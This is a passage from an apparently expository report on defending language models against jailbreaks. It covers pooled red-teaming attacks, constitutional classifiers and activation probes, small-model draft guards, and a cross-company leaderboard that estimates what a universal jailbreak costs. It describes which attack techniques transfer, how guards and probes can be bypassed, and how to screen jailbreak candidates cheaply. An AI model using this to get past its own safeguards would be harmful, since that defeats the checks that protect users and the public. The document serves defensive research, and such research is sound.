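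The usefulness of a pool like this depends on how robust the model in training is. The 2,679 attacks succeeded about 67 times in total on Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked again, so less than 2% of the pool produced roughly a third or more of the successes. The other 2,635 attacks succeeded at most about 45 times. Those 45 might still be valuable, because they show weaknesses that participants attacking Opus directly may have missed, but Anthropic would have to find them among many irrelevant prompts. For the developer of a weak model, the attacks on robust models are an excellent source of training data. The full set succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B.

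The 2025 paper also reports that the same attacks tended to work on models from the same company, which supports the idea that a company with several models can reuse attacks across them.

The competition data also show why a pool of attacks needs grouping and weighting. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, but a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks remained. One participant had written them all from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. To group the attacks, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each submission, then merged the descriptions into 27 strategies. The most successful strategies differed between model families, so a developer that copied one competitor's mix of attacks could be poorly prepared for those most effective against its own model.

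### Who received the attacks

After the later competition, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, received everything. The public received software for running the scenarios and 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had not worked on any closed model. Gray Swan also offers to run its full set of attacks on a developer's model, which shows how often the model fails without revealing the prompts. Dziemian and colleagues say the sharing is for robustness research, which may or may not include training.

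Only Gray Swan and the two governments' institutes therefore hold the complete pool. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would help the makers of weaker models most, but Anthropic was the only developer to receive them. The attacks that every company received came from open-weight models, and the Qwen results suggest that many of these are nearly useless for training the most robust models. Gray Swan had good reason to be careful, because a prompt that is useful for training every developer's model could also be used to attack all of them. But this caution means that the competitions have so far provided less cross-model training data than their size suggests.

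The competition now runs regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Each round can supply attacks on newer models.

### A test with one source left out

None of these results shows that attacks from many models are better training data than the same number of attacks on the target model. WildJailbreak was compared with no safety data or less varied data, and the competitions measured whether attacks transfer, not the effect of training on them. A direct test would be to train two copies of the target, one on attacks made against the target itself and the other on the same number of attacks pooled from several other models. Both copies would get the same harmless requests and the same amount of computation, and both would then be tested on attacks made against a model that had contributed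 nothing to the pool.

With $M$ outside models, the researchers could leave out each in turn. Let $a_{\text{own}}(h)$ be the success rate of model $h$'s attacks on the copy trained on the target's own attacks, and $a_{\text{pool}}(h)$ their success rate on the copy trained on attacks from all the outside models except $h$. The average benefit of pooling is

$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h=1}^{M}\big[a_{\text{own}}(h)-a_{\text{pool}}(h)\big].$$

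If $G$ is clearly above zero, training on pooled attacks protects better against attacks from an unfamiliar source. The researchers would also need to count each copy's false refusals and attack it adaptively, because pooling could protect a model against transferred prompts while making it more vulnerable to direct ones.

Training two more copies would help explain the result. One, trained on attacks from a single outside model, would show whether the number of sources matters. The other, trained on attacks against the target that cover as many mechanisms as the pool does, would show whether the benefit comes only from variety.

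To use the Gray Swan data for this, the researchers would have to leave out whole templates as well as one model's attacks. The same person may have used one template on nine models, so leaving out only one model's attacks could keep the template in the training data. The researchers would also need more than 44 attacks from a robust model, because with 44, each attack changes the success rate by 2.3 percentage points.

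A limited search of the literature in October 2026 found no published experiment of this form on jailbreaks or prompt injection. The closest match is a reading comprehension study by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020). *Beat the AI* paid people to write questions about a passage that a model would answer wrongly, and collected 10,000 training questions for each of three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. It then tested RoBERTa on questions that had beaten an ordinarily trained version of that model. RoBERTa scored 41.0 out of 100 after training on questions that beat RoBERTa, and 39.9 after training on questions that beat the much weaker BiDAF.

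This result is encouraging for pooling. It is also a reason not to judge training data by transfer alone, since examples that beat a weak model improved a strong one almost as much as examples that beat the strong model itself. However, it is not the missing test, because the training questions came from one outside model instead of a pool, and the test questions targeted RoBERTa, not a model left out of training. Learning to answer harder questions may also have little in common with learning to refuse disguised requests.

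Wertheizer and colleagues ran something close to the testing half of the experiment. They tried 2,000 suffix attacks, 100 from each of 20 source models, on five defended models. Their defence, AnchorRep, uses 30 plain harmful requests instead of attacks. It pushes the target's representations of these requests away from another model's, while other terms in the loss protect ordinary answers. On Mistral-7B the success rate of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to 1.1%, and on the other four models it was also 1.1% or lower. Pooled training therefore has to beat both a method that needs no attacks and tuning on attacks from the target alone. AnchorRep was much less effective against attacks that reword the request. TAP, aimed directly at Llama 3 8B, succeeded on 50% of requests before the defence and 42% after, so rewording attacks would be a better test of pooling than suffixes.

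Wertheizer and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed or evaluated a defence for cross-model transfer. The claim about evaluation is too strong, because both *HarmBench* and *MixAT* tested their defended models on prompts developed on other models. But the defended models had trained on attacks against themselves, so a comparison between training on a model's own attacks and training on a pool from many models is still missing. Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI are best placed to run it, since they hold the attacks on all 13 models and could use one of the open-weight models as the target.

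## One guard in front of several language models

Adversarial training requires access to a model's weights. A guard works on a model's input and output text, so nobody has to retrain a model when a company adds one or when a customer, such as a bank, changes supplier.

### What a guard can see

Cai and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 2, an open-weight guard from Meta, detects jailbreaks when it reads only the prompt. It caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that AutoDAN had made against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one example, the guard classified a disguised request for a fake news story as safe when it read only the request, but flagged it when it also read the model's reply.

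A guard that reads the reply can check the text as the model produces it and cut the reply off partway, but by then the user may have seen something harmful.

A developer can make a guard by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions or by fine-tuning a model for the job. Instructions are simpler to set up, but a fine-tuned guard often runs faster and costs less per check, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Anyone can download fine-tuned guards such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, but the report gives no figures for how well either withstands attack.

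### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic turned to guards partly because the improvement from fine-tuning on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding from preliminary experiments and describes the guard Anthropic built instead, starting from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow.

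One of the constitutions covers chemical weapons. Its harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and its harmless ones include explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. The harmless list also contains phishing scams and fake identity documents, because this guard is meant to block only content about chemical weapons. A model behind it still needs other protection against those other harms.

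The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model with no training in refusal writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the same content appears in many forms.
3. A language model reads descriptions of jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
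4. The developer adds ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from its users.

None of the steps requires attacking the model that the guard will protect. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer edits the rules and reruns the process.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the prompt. The other reads only the reply, and after each *token* (a word or piece of a word) it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops there. To test whether it stops early enough, they cut off about 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts at the point where the classifier would have stopped them. In 117 of them (1.17%), the part a user would already have seen was harmful.

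### The prototype and the practical version

The best-known results in the 2025 paper come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending thousands of hours in total. The researchers gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten. A language model compared each answer with those from a version of Claude without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail.

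The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, so none counted as a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six and would have counted if the test had required only a majority. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. They also think many of the highest-scoring answers exploited the grading, for example by being very long, and were less useful than their scores suggest.

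The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. The second system was meant for practical use and had smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless categories and the chemical-weapons rules. In automated tests on kinds of jailbreak left out of its training data, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The guard added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

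The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack but was unusable, and the system that was practical to use had passed only static tests. Sharma and colleagues also built an intermediate version by applying the improved method to the prototype's rules. It refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the participants' old prompts than the prototype had, but the participants never had a chance to attack it.

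In a replay of participants' prompts, the guard stopped far more prompts than the model's own safety training did. About 16% worked on a Claude model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the prompt classifier lowered the success rate to 2%, and adding the reply classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Only 16% worked even without safety training, probably because participants had reworded their requests so heavily to get past the guard that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

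Partial answers may also be worth less than they look. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unprotected model, each step has a 95% chance of success. With the guard, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a full answer and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one that works half the time, so each step succeeds with probability

$$0.6\times 0.95 + 0.4\times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

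The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The calculation is only illustrative, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that an attacker can't retry a failed step, which a real attacker could do.

### How the added cost fell

Most of the 23.7% came from reading prompts. In the sample that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate cost, a prompt, including the earlier conversation, averaged $N = 19{,}323$ tokens and a reply only $M = 607$. If the guard costs $g$ for each token it reads, and the protected model costs $a$ per token of input and $b$ per token of output, the guard adds a fraction

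$$\frac{g\,(N+M)}{a\,N+b\,M}$$

to the bill. Suppose output costs five times as much as input. A guard with a quarter of the model's input price then adds about 22%, and a guard with the same price as the model adds about 89%. A shared guard is therefore a small expense in front of a large model and a heavy one in front of a small model, even though it does the same work for both.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design three times in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One change came after further testing found jailbreaks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. They replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It missed fewer jailbreaks but needed 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

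Next they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the more accurate one. It can afford to be suspicious, since a false alarm leads to a second check and not a refusal. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so with $c_2 = 1$ the average compute was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage design reduced the guard's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

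The last change replaced the first classifier with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model already produces instead of reading text. This takes almost no computation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so $C$ fell to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. The guard decides on that traffic by combining the scores of the probe and the exchange classifier with nearly equal weights.

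| Guard design | Protected model | Guard computation (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
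| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The computation required clearly fell. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

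The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table, because people found so few jailbreaks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The three later designs together had eight in about 993,000 queries, compared with nearly 19 expected at the first design's rate. This is good evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps, but it doesn't show that the probe made the guard harder to beat than the two-classifier version. Cunningham and colleagues also raised the top reward and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two designs, so the effort behind each query may have differed between tests.

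In these tests, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions against the first design, after an average of 27 hours of work, and one did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found such a jailbreak for either later design, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers had spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding one, less than half the estimated time spent on the 2025 prototype.

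The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design, the rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final design refuses slightly more often than the two before it. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the two-classifier design "production-grade" and gives its refusal rate as 0.036%, so readers may see both 0.05% and 0.036% cited for Constitutional Classifiers++.

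### Which parts can move to another model

The rules, the synthetic data and the exchange classifier don't depend on the protected model. A developer can reuse all three with another model but may want to adjust the blocking threshold.

The probe is different. If $a_t$ is the list of the model's activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

$$z_t = w\cdot a_t + k,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $k$. These weights mean nothing on another model, whose activations can differ in number and in what each position stands for. The Frontier Model Forum says that probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model, although this can be quick. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training data, and adding more didn't improve the result.

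Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange. A conversation that ends in a harmful answer may open with an innocent question, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that question too. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight each position in the loss in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. If the average score is −3 during the opening and 2 during the harmful answer, a position in the answer counts about 150 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises confident false alarms.

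This division matters most to customers. The bank can't train a probe for a closed model because it can't see the model's activations. It could run two text classifiers in sequence, but by Cunningham and colleagues' figures that takes about eight times as much computation as the version with a probe. A company with several models of its own can use the same exchange classifier for all of them and train a probe for each.

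Less is known about how well an identical text guard works on different models. Cunningham and colleagues compare guards that protected different versions of Claude, and justify this by citing the 2025 finding that the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is. That is reasonable, but they don't keep the guard the same and change only the model behind it. Anthropic also developed all of the protected models and the models it made the guards from.

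### Small models as an early warning

Cai and colleagues put the same guard in front of models from three companies. Their design relies on transfer, which usually helps the attacker. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a tiny one, the tiny model's answer can reveal the attack before the prompt reaches the large model.

When a prompt arrives, the small model writes 20 draft answers. Llama Guard 2 reads each draft together with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. If $\ell_i$ is 1 for an unsafe draft and 0 for a safe one, the guard blocks the prompt when

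$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\ell_i > 0.15,$$

that is, when at least four drafts are unsafe. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model, whose answer gets no further check. The drafts can be clumsy or wrong, since no user ever reads them.

The guard can work even if jailbreaks don't transfer reliably. Suppose it blocks a prompt when at least four of 20 drafts are unsafe, and that the drafts are independent. A jailbreak that produces an unsafe draft 30% of the time would be blocked about 89% of the time, while a harmless prompt that produces one 1% of the time would be blocked about 0.004% of the time. But a jailbreak that succeeds on only 10% of drafts would be blocked just 13% of the time, so the guard would miss most attacks that transfer weakly.

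To measure transfer, Cai and colleagues generated 30,000 prompts with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against three target models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. They tried the prompts on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion weights. The prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because they all come from 50 harmful requests and many are successive steps of the same search. GCG's suffixes transferred to some small models up to 88% of the time. AutoDAN's transfer rate never exceeded 53% and was mostly below 20%.

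Cai and colleagues then tested two of the six, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, as draft writers. With OPT-125M, missed jailbreaks fell by an average of 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 32.9%, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG and under 8% for AutoDAN, so the average describes neither attack well. It is unclear whether these figures are percentages of the jailbreaks previously missed or percentage points.

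Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's actual answer, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%. The draft guard did better on Llama 3 against every attack tested, but the large standard deviation means that results on other models were very uneven. The most likely reason drafts can beat the real answer is that 20 drafts give the guard 20 chances to notice a problem instead of one.

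The difference in speed is much larger. Llama Guard 2 took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to block an attack from the prompt alone, and the draft guard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Waiting for the large model's answer took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than 334 seconds with Qwen1.5. Cai and colleagues report a 97% reduction in time for Llama 3.

These times cover only attacks that the guard correctly blocked, where a guard that acts early saves the most time. The large models also ran on a single A100 GPU, and hardly any commercial service would take five minutes to answer. In addition, a guard like Anthropic's checks the answer as it appears. For harmless prompts, the draft guard saves no time and delays the first word of the answer. Cai and colleagues put this delay at 0.59% of the total time. A one-second delay is about 0.6% of an answer that takes nearly three minutes, but 10% of one that takes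 ten seconds.

The guard passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 without drafts. The prompts were everyday questions from standard tests and did not include the kind of harmless prompts that look harmful, which caused many false refusals in WildJailbreak. In a separate analysis in the paper, accuracy reaches 95% at a threshold of 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with 98% at the stricter threshold of 0.15.

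All three target models date from the first half of 2024, about two years before the paper came out. That weakens the case for using the design today, but it's hard to say by how much. In the Gray Swan competitions, attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, and a draft guard depends on transfer in this direction. But those weaker models were still capable agents. A model with 125 million weights may not be able to follow a long role-play or decode a cipher, and its drafts would then look harmless only because it had failed to interpret the prompt. As large models improve, attackers can use more disguises that tiny models can't interpret.

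The two SmolLM2 models were harder to jailbreak than SmolLM-135M, which makes them worse detectors. Cai and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the draft model and try to avoid triggering it. They argue that such attacks are difficult because the draft model and the model it guards divide text into different tokens. This would hinder a gradient-based search, but not someone who rewrites prompts by hand.

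### When every model depends on one guard

A prompt that gets past a shared guard reaches every model behind it, and only each model's own safety training is left to stop it. A software bug can also weaken a guard. During the 2025 tests, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a problem. In shared software, a bug like that would affect every model, however good the classifier was.

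Defenders of guards reply that a guard is one layer among several, as in the layered products that AISI has tested, and that different layers fail on different prompts. Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that two guards that work in different ways protect better than two of the same type. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack testing, the scores of the probe and the exchange classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks, with less computation, than combining the two text classifiers.

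The evidence comes from a fixed set of exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each combination on the same set they used to measure success, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. The probe and the text classifiers learned from the same synthetic data, so if the written rules leave out a dangerous topic, all of them will probably miss it, and correlations measured on known topics would not reveal the gap.

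Anthropic adds that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal activations. This may be true, but Anthropic doesn't give enough support for it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that effective jailbreaks make a prompt look less harmful in the model's own representations, which are the probe's input. Such a jailbreak could make the model less likely to refuse and the probe less likely to flag the prompt.

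The guard's design can reduce the risk of shared failure. A company with several models could use the same text classifier for all of them and train a separate probe on each. One update to the classifier would still reach every model, but an attacker would face a somewhat different guard on each. Similar models would probably have similar probes, and models from one company tend to be similar. To check, the company could take prompts that got past the complete guard on one model and try them on the others.

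## Running the same attacks against several companies' models

By running the same attacks on several companies' models, a developer can learn whether competitors already stop the attacks that get through its own safeguards. The most detailed test of this kind is the AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026 by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

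### How the leaderboard counts a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester built another 500 from blocks that tend to work. Every attack is static, although some include a scripted follow-up message.

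The attacks carried harmful requests from five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were highly technical and hard to justify for any harmless purpose, and half were less technical but plainly harmful. A reply counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rated it compliant and relevant and found that it contained at least half of the harmful details on that request's checklist.

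Running every attack on all 360 requests would take 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests from each domain and kept it for a domain if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 other requests from that domain and kept it if it worked on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as universal for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75%. The first round takes a ninth of the 540,000 prompts and discards few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it, and one that works on 20% has about a 6% chance.

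On 600 replies labeled by humans, the judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks.

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks (of 500) | Estimated cost per jailbreak, random search |
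|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The models differed much less when Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. A developer that tested only plain requests would have concluded that all four models were well protected.

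### Where the cost figures come from

The $58 and $278 figures are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it.

Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who goes through random candidates one at a time. The attacker tries each on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, tests it on 103 requests in total if it survives, and stops at the first one that passes. The 103 comes from a standard sample-size formula. The attacker accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a candidate whose true success rate is only 75%, and wants an 80% chance of passing one whose rate is 85%:

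$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times 0.15}}{0.85-0.75}\right)^2\approx 102.6,$$

which rounds up to 103.

Let $c$ be the average price of one attempt, $s$ the average chance that a candidate survives the 8-request screen, $N$ the number of candidates, and $w_v$ the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests. The expected cost is

$$c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\times R.$$

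The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate, and the fraction is the number of candidates the attacker expects to go through. $R$ is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and grows as they share more building blocks. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of 1,000 candidates survive the screen, the $w_v$ add up to 20, and $R$ is 2. The attacker then expects to make an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 100 candidates, for a total of $87.50. Making all 103 attempts on every candidate would cost $515.

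The factor $R$ is open to question because, in a random order, 20 similar successes turn up as soon, on average, as 20 different ones. Timm and colleagues include it because a model that fails against ten versions of one idea is less exposed than one that fails against ten different ideas. That is a reasonable way to measure weakness, but it isn't strictly a cost.

If the search finds nothing, the sum of the $w_v$ is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. Timm and colleagues then use a statistical bound. If a share $p$ of all candidates is universal, the chance that $N$ random ones include none is

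$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN},$$

which falls to 5% when $pN=-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. So finding none among 1,000 still allows for about three in every 1,000. Putting 3 in place of the sum means that the attacker expects to go through at least 333 candidates. From this bound Timm and colleagues arrive at $14,200.

This is a bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three in 1,000 candidates are universal, there is a 26% chance of finding at least one among the first 100. The dollar figure is also hard to check because the report doesn't give the price per attempt. Under the formula, the figure should vary with each model's prices, yet the report's main estimate is $14,200 for every model and domain where it found no universal candidate. Testing every candidate in full should also cost much more than screening first, but the bound without screening is the same $14,200,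 and the other screening settings bring it no lower than $12,500. The headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap holds for Grok, where the ratio is about 245, but not for Gemini, where it is about 51.

The modelled costs by domain are more informative than the averages.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | none found | none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
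| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, although the costs varied widely. Gemini's median cost across the domains ranged from $285 to about $3,300, depending on how the attacker screened candidates. The ranking of domains by cost is less reliable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed. The announcement also states that a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain, which the biology result contradicts.

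An attacker who can choose a model will pick the one that costs least to break, which was Grok in four of the five domains. If SpaceXAI alone had made Grok as robust as Claude, the attacker could have switched to Gemini for two to three times as much, still under $600. Protecting the public therefore depends on several companies fixing their models, which no developer can achieve by tuning only its own.

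### Attacks and techniques that carried over

Of the same 500 expert-guided attacks, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. That is at least half of the attacks that were universal on Gemini. None was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the results of the Gray Swan competitions, where attacks that had worked on a weak model rarely worked on the most robust ones. But these counts would not include an attack that got Claude to answer only a few requests.

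Most of the jailbreaks found by random search were universal in a single domain, while the expert-guided ones more often covered three or more. Still, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain. A developer can therefore use a cheap random search to learn where a model is weak, even though it will find few of the jailbreaks that exist there.

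Some techniques raised the success rate on both models in every domain, while others helped only in some combinations of model and domain. The Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*), describe the core techniques as mostly social engineering and pressure, with scrambled text adding little. Angell and colleagues similarly found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers.

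Timm and colleagues reused the mechanisms of public jailbreaks but not their wording, which they expected companies to have patched. Some companies don't even patch the wording. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. In every domain they tested, low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so an attacker could use it even if all four companies on the leaderboard fixed their models.

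### Grok's repair in one domain

Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5. In biology, the expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the number was similar or higher for Grok 4.5, and random search found more universal jailbreaks against it overall.

A likely explanation appears in the report's appendix, which lists how often each company's service rejected plain harmful requests before the model wrote anything. Grok 4.5's service rejected more than 80% of the biological requests, 39% of the chemical ones and at most 8% in any other domain. Google's service rejected nearly all biological requests and almost nothing else. Both companies seem to have put a guard in front of the model for biology and relied mainly on the model's own training elsewhere. Biology is also the only domain in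 which neither model had a universal jailbreak.

This evidence is indirect because the report has no such figures for Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI may have had the guard all along and changed something else. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's service rejected almost none of the chemical requests up front, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in that domain. A weak filter may achieve little, since chemistry had the lowest modelled cost of Grok's domains despite the 39%.

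Some biological requests may still work despite the drop from ten to zero, because an attack disappears from the count if its success rate falls from 76% to 74%. Still, a drop this large probably means the company chose to focus on this domain, and the other domains did not improve as a side effect.

### The Minimal Standard and objections to the results

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested can reliably get usable help in the five domains. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop, though passing doesn't show that a model is secure.

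To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. Developers should monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers, because the model may reason in plain language before giving an encoded answer. They should train probes on the model's internal activations, and add input and output guards that can decode common disguises and assess the whole conversation. They should also train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, test combinations of attacks, and turn each jailbreak they find into a template for later tests.

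The leaderboard doesn't test this advice, because nobody outside the companies could switch a layer off and measure the difference. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) attributes the robust models' results to their independent layers. That is plausible, because Anthropic had used its classifiers since May 2025 and OpenAI had introduced layered safeguards that July. But four models are too few to separate the effect of layers from other differences between the companies.

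Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. FAR.AI largely concedes that its test was limited in scope, and it didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker. But severity can't explain the gap between the models, since FAR.AI gave all four the same requests and used the same judge.

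The leaderboard also doesn't measure false refusals, which is a more serious omission. A model that refused everything would tie for first place with Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's service rejected all the plain harmful requests, but the leaderboard has no harmless biology or chemistry questions to show whether it would reject those too. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another benchmark covering several companies, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and false refusals.

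The attacks were also static, and people who adapt their attacks do better. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a test in which its investigators tried to get attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), all four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours. The two tests don't conflict, because the investigators used older consumer versions and needed only one plan from each. But the zeros in the leaderboard don't mean that persistent people will fail.

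FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but a limited search found no results after July. In August, an index from the security vendor F5, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. All four companies have released newer models since then, so the July ranking may no longer hold.

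### Three other designs

MLCommons, an industry body that builds shared benchmarks, compares each model with itself. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, measure how often a model replies safely to a set of hazardous prompts, then add public jailbreaks to the same prompts and measure again. The *resilience gap* is

$$\text{safe rate without attacks} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

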